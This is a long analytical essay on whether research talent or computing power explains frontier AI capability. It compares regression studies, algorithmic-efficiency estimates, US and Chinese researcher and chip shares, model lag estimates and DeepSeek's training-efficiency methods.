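Across all models, Microsoft is about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among large models the two are nearly level. If this advantage mainly reflected the ability of Microsoft's staff, it should not shrink so much as models get larger. Microsoft is best known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Phi as an example of how far such data can reduce the compute a model needs. Synthetic data, which other developers can also make, therefore probably explains much of Microsoft's figure of 60.5.

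The estimates are also too imprecise to use for the companies that matter most at the frontier. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's 95 percent interval runs from a factor of about 0.2 to more than 500, so it isn't possible to tell from these data whether its people used compute better or worse than a small developer's staff would have.

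The 41-fold spread in efficiency between one developer's models is also a problem for talent measures. The people who built these models largely worked for the same company in the same country, so no national headcount can explain the differences between them. Some of the spread is surely due to errors in the compute figures, and some will be due to luck or to models being specialised for other tasks.

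The regression's term for scale also partly reflects talent. A lab can't get 5,000 times more out of a training run just by adding 5,000 times as many chips. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4, according to notes in *GPT 4.5*. No single cluster was large enough, so the engineers had to spread the run over several. The regression counts the result of their work as compute. A less capable team with the same chips might have had a failed run, and failed runs rarely appear in a dataset of released models. Separating this skill from the hardware would require data on the teams, but labs closely guard how they organise them, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*.

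Treating compute as the alternative to talent is also a problem because investors fund people they believe in, and that money buys chips. If good researchers raise a lab's score mainly by attracting compute, a regression that holds compute fixed removes that effect. A small developer effect is therefore compatible with talent being very important to a company, though it does suggest that talent without chips doesn't get a company to the frontier.

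Researchers are largely responsible for shared progress, but the equation's term for it measures what everyone gained, wherever the discoveries were made. A country could contribute half of the world's useful ideas and have no advantage in this equation.

### How far the result reaches

The finding about the frontier depends on a few compute figures, and two of the most important look wrong. One is GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.AI that works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at normal utilisation gives only 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the figure were 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and β stayed the same, scale would contribute about 2.0 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds instead of 2.9, which would still be by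 far the largest part.

The other figure matters more for the question of talent. Mertens and colleagues dropped the LifeArchitect estimates to check that their result didn't depend on guesses about closed models. This left DeepSeek V3 as the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2 percent. Scale still seemed to explain most of the improvement over Llama 2 70B, because they entered V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what their formula gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. But V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's training. Even at their theoretical maximum speed, DeepSeek's chips could not have done a third of 10^25.8 FLOP in that time.

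Counting only its 37 billion active parameters, V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, only four times as much as Llama 2 70B. Scale would then explain roughly a quarter of the improvement, and better methods, data and teacher models would explain the rest. The correction would also move DeepSeek up the table of developers, but finding out how far would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model and rerunning the regression, since β would change too. As things stand, scale dominates for GPT-4.5 but not for V3, the best open model of its time.

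Some estimates of closed models' training compute are based on benchmark scores, so using them to explain those scores would be circular. Epoch AI, for example, inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

MMLU-Pro is also a narrow test. It depends heavily on knowledge, and GPT-4.5 already scored 85 percent, which left little room to distinguish better models. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found shared progress worth a factor of 11 and a 186-fold spread between models from the same developer. Compute still explained about three quarters of the best models' scores.

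Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a check with newer models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, some released as late as March 2026. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. This ceiling barely moved on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. When they applied a curve fitted to one period to the next, the share of models at or below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

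This fits an odd result from Mertens and colleagues. All of the 7.5-fold shared progress they measured came before mid-2024, and they found none between their second and third periods. On tests of knowledge, compute seems to set a fairly firm limit that clever training methods do little to raise. The pattern looks different in mathematics and coding, where developers have since concentrated their efforts.

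Neither study deals well with that later work. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. When they included these models, their estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale fell, though scale remained the largest factor. The omission has become more serious over time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from further training, especially reinforcement learning.

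GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A regression of performance on final-run compute would attribute GPT-5's better scores to OpenAI's skill. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the regression would attribute some of the effect of research compute to talent.

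A broader index makes the test less narrow but doesn't solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on the common scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress. Differences in talent among the leading labs could therefore explain a gap of only a few months.

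### Progress that pays off only at scale

Researchers' main contribution should show up in algorithmic efficiency, but estimates of it vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It used data from hundreds of models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The updated 95 percent interval for the annual efficiency gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho has since acknowledged, in Epoch AI's review, that the study treated all labs as equally efficient at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this alone could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

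How much credit researchers deserve depends on how fast efficiency improves. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency triples every year, it accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's current best guess, it accounts for nearly 60 percent. Both shares are far above what Mertens and colleagues found for GPT-4.5.

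Measured efficiency can rise without a new idea. In retraining experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) found that most changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by less than half. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move from the earlier LSTM design to the Transformer, together improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

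They then compared the two designs at increasing amounts of compute. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls as A · C^(−a) for the LSTM and as B · C^(−b) for the Transformer, with b larger than a. A Transformer can match an LSTM that used compute C with only C / f(C), where

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

The exponent on C is positive, so the saving grows with compute. A single invention therefore looks like steady progress as long as labs keep buying chips. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the Transformer and another 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and data. Their revised total is 3,360-fold, about half the 6,930-fold in the first version. These two changes still account for all but a factor of 2.6 of the total, or 88 percent on a logarithmic scale.

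Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across several orders of magnitude of compute from experiments that stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP or earlier, so a small error in either exponent becomes a large error in the total. They also left out reinforcement learning and ran no experiments on data. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in tiny models, where innovations they had classed as independent of compute gave up to a 3.5-fold gain and those classed as dependent on it did harm. At the larger size they tested, the dependent innovations stopped doing harm but still did not help.

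The main rival explanation is better data, which Beren Millidge argues for in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gains they measured are small compared with the historical estimates, and they suspect that careful filtering helps large models less. They also think that model research mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible, which efficiency measures don't capture and regressions like Mertens and colleagues' attribute to scale.

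Innovations that yield larger gains at larger scale put a skilled team with little compute at a disadvantage. In figures that Epoch AI takes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a lab with ten times its rival's compute gets an efficiency gain about 2.6 times as large from the same innovation. If the lab with less compute makes the discovery and publishes it, the gap between the two grows from tenfold to about 26-fold, measured by the compute the older design would have needed.

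The team may not recognise its best ideas, because an innovation that works well at scale can look mediocre in a small test. Small tests can also flatter weak ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's training, has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. If that happens often, it supports the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution.

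Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers some evidence on the other side. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, and a quarter needed almost no computation. The Transformer was developed on one machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

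His figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether an idea holds up in a large model, so they understate the computation needed. But they are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, since an idea can take little computation to find and a lot to benefit from. The number of good researchers may then help to predict where new methods come from, even among countries with few chips, and still be a poor guide to who builds the best model with them. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s.

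## Comparing countries: talent, computing power, money and models

China has more top AI researchers than the United States but far fewer chips. If talent decides who builds the best models, China should be ahead, or at least catching up. Comparing the two countries tests this directly, although the data on both talent and models are unreliable and very few countries are near the frontier.

### How China overtook the United States in the count

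In the Carnegie Endowment count, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 46 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2025, while the share working in China rose from 27 percent to 41 percent.

China's share rose because its universities produced more of these researchers and because more of them stayed. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top researchers with a Chinese first degree rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of that group working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. Multiplying the two shows that researchers who both studied and work in China rose from 26 to 39 percent of all top researchers, so they make up nearly all of China's total. The two changes contributed about equally to the rise.

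The United States relies on researchers from other countries. Thirteen percent of top researchers have an American first degree, and 89 percent of them stay in the country. They make up about 12 percentage points of its 34 percent share of top researchers, and people with foreign first degrees make up the other 22. For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

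That makes the American position sensitive to immigration. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year. People who are already there mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who had worked at American institutions, 87 were still at one six years later.

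Other counts differ on which country is ahead. Stanford HAI, which counts developers as well as researchers, finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from the research-data company Digital Science, in which China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. TIME has attributed the American lead in language models to control of chips and a "larger share of top talent". The United States no longer has that larger share in the Carnegie count, but it still leads in models.

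### Who the count misses

The three institutions where most of the counted researchers work are Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Universities rarely build frontier models any more. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia, working alone, produced one. Epoch AI selects "notable" models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. Even among the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang found only 41 at companies of any kind.

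OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models or of the datasets used to train them. This makes it more likely that Google lost first place to Peking University partly because of its publication policy.

The comparison over time also has problems. Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 and 28 percent for the same year. By the second pair of figures, the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12. The conference has also grown. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the previous edition of the count, records 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, and the 2025 conference accepted 5,823. A "top researcher" in 2025 therefore belongs to a much larger group than one in 2019. If Chinese universities have added researchers fastest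 just below the very top, China's share would rise even if nothing had changed among the best few hundred people.

The sampling also changed from the small random samples of earlier editions. For 2025, Ma and Yang used career histories that researchers had entered on OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions. They processed these with AI tools and human checks (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The sample includes more than 10,000 people, so chance errors are tiny. But it leaves out 60 percent of the authors, and those with complete profiles may differ from the rest. If the share of missing authors working in the United States were about 5 percentage points higher than the share working in China, the two countries would be level.

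The broad picture is still probably right. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the authors' institutions for every paper accepted at the same conference and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco were the three hubs. In 2019, China had 11 percent of the researchers and the United States had 59 percent. China's rise since then is also far too large for changes in method to explain, though its 7-point lead is less certain.

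### Chips and money

The United States leads China in compute by much more than China leads in talent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

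| | Top researchers by place of work, 2025 | AI compute added since 2022 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 percent | 72 percent | 50 |
| China | 41 percent | about 10 percent | 30 |
| All other countries | 25 percent | about 18 percent | about 15 |

China does better by number of chips, with 18 percent of the world's total, but many of them are weaker models. That figure comes from a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which also puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and roughly 4 percent of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports. Even if the customs records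 missed all of these chips, the United States would have about five times as much compute as China.

China's own chip production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

Money follows a similar pattern. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025, about half of the $582 billion invested in AI worldwide, according to Caixin Global (2026). Investment figures for China are hard to compare because the state funds a good deal of AI development, but revenue provides another comparison. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This difference affects how much computing power labs can buy. Anthropic spent over ten times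 as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

These shares can replace the round numbers in the earlier example of countries A and B. China has 1.2 times as many top researchers, and the United States has 7.2 times as much compute. If both devote the same proportion of their compute to research, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives the United States 1.3 times China's research effort when the output elasticity of research compute is 0.2, and 3.8 times when it is 0.7. China would be ahead only if the elasticity were below about 0.09, less than half the lowest published estimate.

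The same figures give a rough prediction of the capability lag. Suppose that methods spread immediately, so that the two countries differ only in training compute. At the frontier, training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A country with 1/7.2 of the leader's compute is then behind by

ln(7.2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.73 years,

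or about nine months. If methods didn't spread at all, the lag would be about 10 months at the lower elasticity and 15 at the higher one. The calculation is crude. It treats each country as one big lab, whereas in practice several labs and many customers share the chips. But it suggests that China's shortage of compute is enough to put it nine months behind even if its researchers are every bit as good as America's.

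### How far behind Chinese models are

China's lag on the Epoch AI index averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, but it ranged from four months to 14 and did not shrink steadily. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a model that scored about 145. Over the same months the best American score rose from 147, for xAI's Grok 4, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so China's shortfall grew from 2 points to 9. CAISI saw the same plateau in November 2025, when it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

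Estimates of the gap for 2026 differ more. The lowest are for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* cites the same figure from a report by Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

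| Period | Source | Models compared with the US frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Best Chinese models | 5 months |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |

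Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the tests contain. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78, and on a set of hacking exercises it scored 32 percent against 71. Chinese models seem closest on well-known tests with short answers and furthest behind on long tasks that their developers haven't seen.

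Newer Chinese models have improved on long tasks but still trail the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July, while the best American models reached 28.5.

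Percentage gaps in benchmark scores are another common measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to 6 percent in June 2026, from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. But Stanford's index had reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April, two months before Bloomberg's "record low" of 6 percent. These percentages depend so much on the choice of tests that they can only be compared within the same series.

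Lags measured in months are also flawed, because they depend on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, its frontier score rose by 14 points a year. At that rate, China's 9-point shortfall at the end of 2025 equals seven to eight months. Open-weight models have trailed by a similar 8 points on average in 2026, but Epoch AI equates that gap with only four months because the frontier has been rising faster. Much of the apparent narrowing may therefore be due to faster American progress. A lag based on released models will also be too short if American labs hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese labs do.

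The most recent evidence on the gap between Chinese and American models is mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match a closed American one, though it remains 11 to 12 points below the best model on the Artificial Analysis index. A week earlier, Ahmed had warned of a lag of up to nine months, also citing a crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. A fair estimate of the lag in 2026 is four to eight months, with the lower end for popular benchmarks and the upper end for unpublished ones.

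### Testing the count against the models

A talent measure could be useful for identifying the leading country, predicting whether the gap will narrow, or warning of a change some years ahead.

The count is a poor guide to which country leads. By place of work, the United States had the most researchers in 2019 and 2022, when it led, but China had the most in 2025, when the United States still led. By first degree, China had the most in all three years. In 2019, 29 percent of the researchers had a Chinese first degree and 20 percent an American one. Choosing the United States every time would have been more accurate than either version of the count, and so would choosing the country with the most chips.

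Talent by place of work does somewhat better at predicting the direction of change. On this measure, China went from 48 points behind in 2019 to 19 points behind in 2022 and 7 points ahead in 2025. A forecaster using these figures would have expected the lag in capability to shrink every year. It didn't shrink until 2026, and then it shrank in months but hardly in points. Chips aren't a clearly reliable predictor of the change either. Epoch AI suggests that the lag stayed roughly constant because the compute gap did, but calls this a weak guess. If so, the lag should have grown in the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute rose. But chips installed in those months may not affect released models until 2027, so it is too early to count this as a failure.

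The possibility that capability follows talent by some years is the hardest to rule out. If the shares moved in a straight line between the 2022 and 2025 conferences, China overtook the United States around the beginning of 2025. Chinese models would then take the lead in early 2028 if the delay is three years, or in early 2030 if it is five, and neither date has arrived.

If the delay were three years, China's rapid gains between 2019 and 2022 should have made the lag shrink steadily between 2022 and 2025, but it fluctuated. With a five-year delay, the effect of those gains would fall between 2024 and 2027, which fits the shorter lags of 2026. But that is only one data point, and distillation or faster reasoning methods could explain the shorter lags equally well. A Chinese lead in 2030 would not settle the question either, because China might have far more of its own chips by then.

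Causation may also run from models to researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that China had few places to work at the frontier five or ten years ago, and that Chinese companies now offer that chance. Ma and Yang cite China's booming AI industry as one reason graduates stay. If so, China's talent share has risen partly because its models improved, and to that extent the count follows capability instead of predicting it.

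### Countries with talent and no frontier model

South Korea has the strongest talent figures outside the two leaders. KAIST has risen 12 places since 2022, and 77 percent of South Korea's top researchers stay in the country, a higher share than in China. South Korea also produced five notable models in 2025, the third-largest number of any country, though none was at the frontier. LG's research arm appears to account for four of them. Talent may help to explain the order of countries below the two leaders, but South Korea needed a large industrial group to turn its talent into models.

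Singapore has two universities among the top 20 institutions, and Stanford HAI ranks it and Switzerland highest for AI researchers and developers per head. The Next Web (2026) puts its AI adoption rate at 61 percent, against 28 percent in the United States. Yet Singapore doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025. A high density of researchers doesn't help much with a project that needs hundreds of them and a huge number of chips.

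Canada and France have one notable model each. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning in Toronto and Montreal, but American companies built the largest models based on it. France came closer to the frontier than its single model suggests. Mistral Medium 3, from the Paris company Mistral, scored 135 on the Epoch AI index in May 2025, eight months after OpenAI's o1-mini passed that level. This lag is about the same as China's average, but the score is uncertain enough that the real lag could be over two years. DeepSeek's R1 had reached 139 in January, so France was still well behind China.

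India is weak in both talent and models at this level, so its case is consistent with almost any theory of how the two are related. Its share of top researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, no Indian institution made the ranking in either year, and Stanford HAI's chart shows no notable Indian model.

Britain's place depends on how one assigns models to countries. Stanford HAI credits it with one notable model in 2025. But Google DeepMind is based in London, and Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model at the end of 2025, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If the model counts as British, Britain was at the frontier with a small fraction of the world's researchers and compute. However, Google, an American company, has owned DeepMind since 2014 and supplies its money and chips. The example supports the view that good people are necessary,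 since Google keeps a large team in London when it could hire anywhere, but it also shows that a country can have those people without controlling the model they build.

The United Arab Emirates has started with capital and left local talent for later. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, ranks it second in the world for AI compute, with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s. That figure must include planned data centres, because it exceeds Stanford HAI's total for the whole world. As of 2025 the Emirates had no model in Stanford HAI's chart. If the planned chips arrive and Emirati labs use them, the country will be a good test of whether a country can use money to attract the researchers it lacks from abroad. If American companies rent most of the capacity, it will add to American capability instead.

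Training a frontier model now costs too much for talent to make a difference in most countries. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's data that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that the cost of training at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. They conclude that smaller countries can realistically control how they run and use models, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. The lack of a frontier model in South Korea or Singapore therefore shows that talent is not sufficient, but it doesn't show how much additional talent would help a country that already has the chips.

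### Too few countries and too many shared causes

Only two countries compete at the frontier, so any input the United States has more of will appear to predict capability. It leads in compute, private investment, AI revenue, data centres and researchers' pay, and also in talent by Stanford HAI's count. A random guess would pick the right leader half the time. Adding more editions of the talent count doesn't help much, because the same two countries appear each time and their positions change slowly.

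Comparing more countries would add only limited evidence. With ten countries, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a correlation that high could arise simply because the United States and China are large and rich, and most of the other eight countries would be tied at one notable model or none.

Money and computing power also attract talent. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Labs with money can therefore hire the people they want, and those people also get more chips for their experiments. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Comparing countries can't show whether compute helps produce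 such ideas or attracts people who would have had them anyway.

Talent can also attract money, even when only one researcher moves. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, was one of only ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 who moved back to China. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. He now runs the company and has raised more than a billion dollars for it. In the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, his return would change the national shares by only 0.15 of a percentage point.

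## DeepSeek: what a lab short of chips shows about talent

People who think good researchers can make up for missing chips usually point to DeepSeek, a lab that the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. DeepSeek has trained models close to the best American ones with far less compute. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, call the lab an early warning that human capital matters in geopolitics, not only hardware or algorithms. DeepSeek is unusually easy to study because it publishes its methods in detail and lists its staff as authors.

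### How close each model came

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. R1 matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on reasoning tasks. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so R1 was at most four months behind on these tasks.

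The table compares DeepSeek's main models with American ones, using DeepSeek's own tests. It estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, except for R1, where the figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Similar American model | Age of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4o | 7 months |
| R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | o1 | 1 month |
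| V3.2 | December 2025 | At least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | GPT-5 | 4 months |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |

DeepSeek became less confident during 2025. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it rated its new model equal to GPT-5 on reasoning and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but warned that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening. One reason it gave was that developers of open models used too little compute for *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that reasons and follows instructions. Post-training had taken up less than 0.2 percent of V3's GPU-hours, not counting the work on R1. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training run, and it credits the gains in reasoning to this extra compute.

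DeepSeek also built an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, that could reason for longer. It matched Gemini 3 Pro on programming contests, but used about 77,000 tokens per problem compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek limited the standard version to shorter answers to reduce the cost of running it. A lab can therefore gain some capability by letting a model reason for longer, but each use of the model then takes more chip time.

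V4 did best on contest problems. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company reports a programming rating of 3,206, just above GPT-5.4's 3,168. V4 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems (38 percent against 61), and on a test of factual knowledge (58 percent against 76).

Outside tests have been less favourable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time. In the spring of 2026, CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5. DeepSeek had claimed that level for V3.2 on reasoning four months earlier, so its choice of tests probably makes its models look stronger than they are.

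### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek's largest saving in training comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which splits part of each layer into many small networks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and picks the few that score highest. Those experts process the token, and the model adds up their results, weighted by score. In V3 the router picks 8 of 256 experts, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes, and a shared part of the layer handles every token.

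V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation per token that a conventional model of the same size would. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of that size would also be better. DeepSeek's earlier V2 gives a more realistic figure. By the company's account, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than the lab's previous conventional model and performed much better. V2 used 69 percent fewer parameters per token, so the saving was smaller than the parameter count implied, probably because the experts are on different chips and tokens have to be sent between them.

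The design works poorly if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because the others learn little and their chips stand idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. In V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. The bonus falls when an expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused.

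DeepSeek's V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design that other labs had developed earlier. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design to a Google translation model of 2020 and to Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023.

A second method saves memory when the model is in use. To write the next token, a model uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the token's content. In a long conversation these lists can fill a chip's memory. Earlier ways of shrinking them made models worse, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In V2 this cut the memory needed for them by 93.3 percent, and the model could generate text almost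 six times as fast.

Later versions go further. V3.2 looks back at only the 2,048 most relevant tokens, which are selected by a small component that takes little compute. V4 also merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and a tenth of its memory. These savings come when the model is running, but they also help with training by reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate huge numbers of long answers.

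A third method is to train with less precise numbers. Developers usually store most of the numbers in a training run in 16 bits, while V3 uses 8 bits for most of its heavy calculations, which in theory doubles their speed. But 8 bits allow only 256 values. If one number in a large block is huge, the scale has to stretch to fit it, and the small numbers all round to nearly the same value. DeepSeek therefore gives each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. DeepSeek also found that its chips lost accuracy when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of up to 2 percent, so it moves the running totals to a more precise format at short intervals. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit model's prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

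DeepSeek had to train V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. Moving data between machines took about as long as the calculations, so the engineers rearranged the work to do both at once. The training run achieved about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. That rate is ordinary for a large run, which suggests that clever engineering made restricted chips work about as well as unrestricted ones usually do, and that most of the remaining savings came from the model's design.

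### What V3 cost

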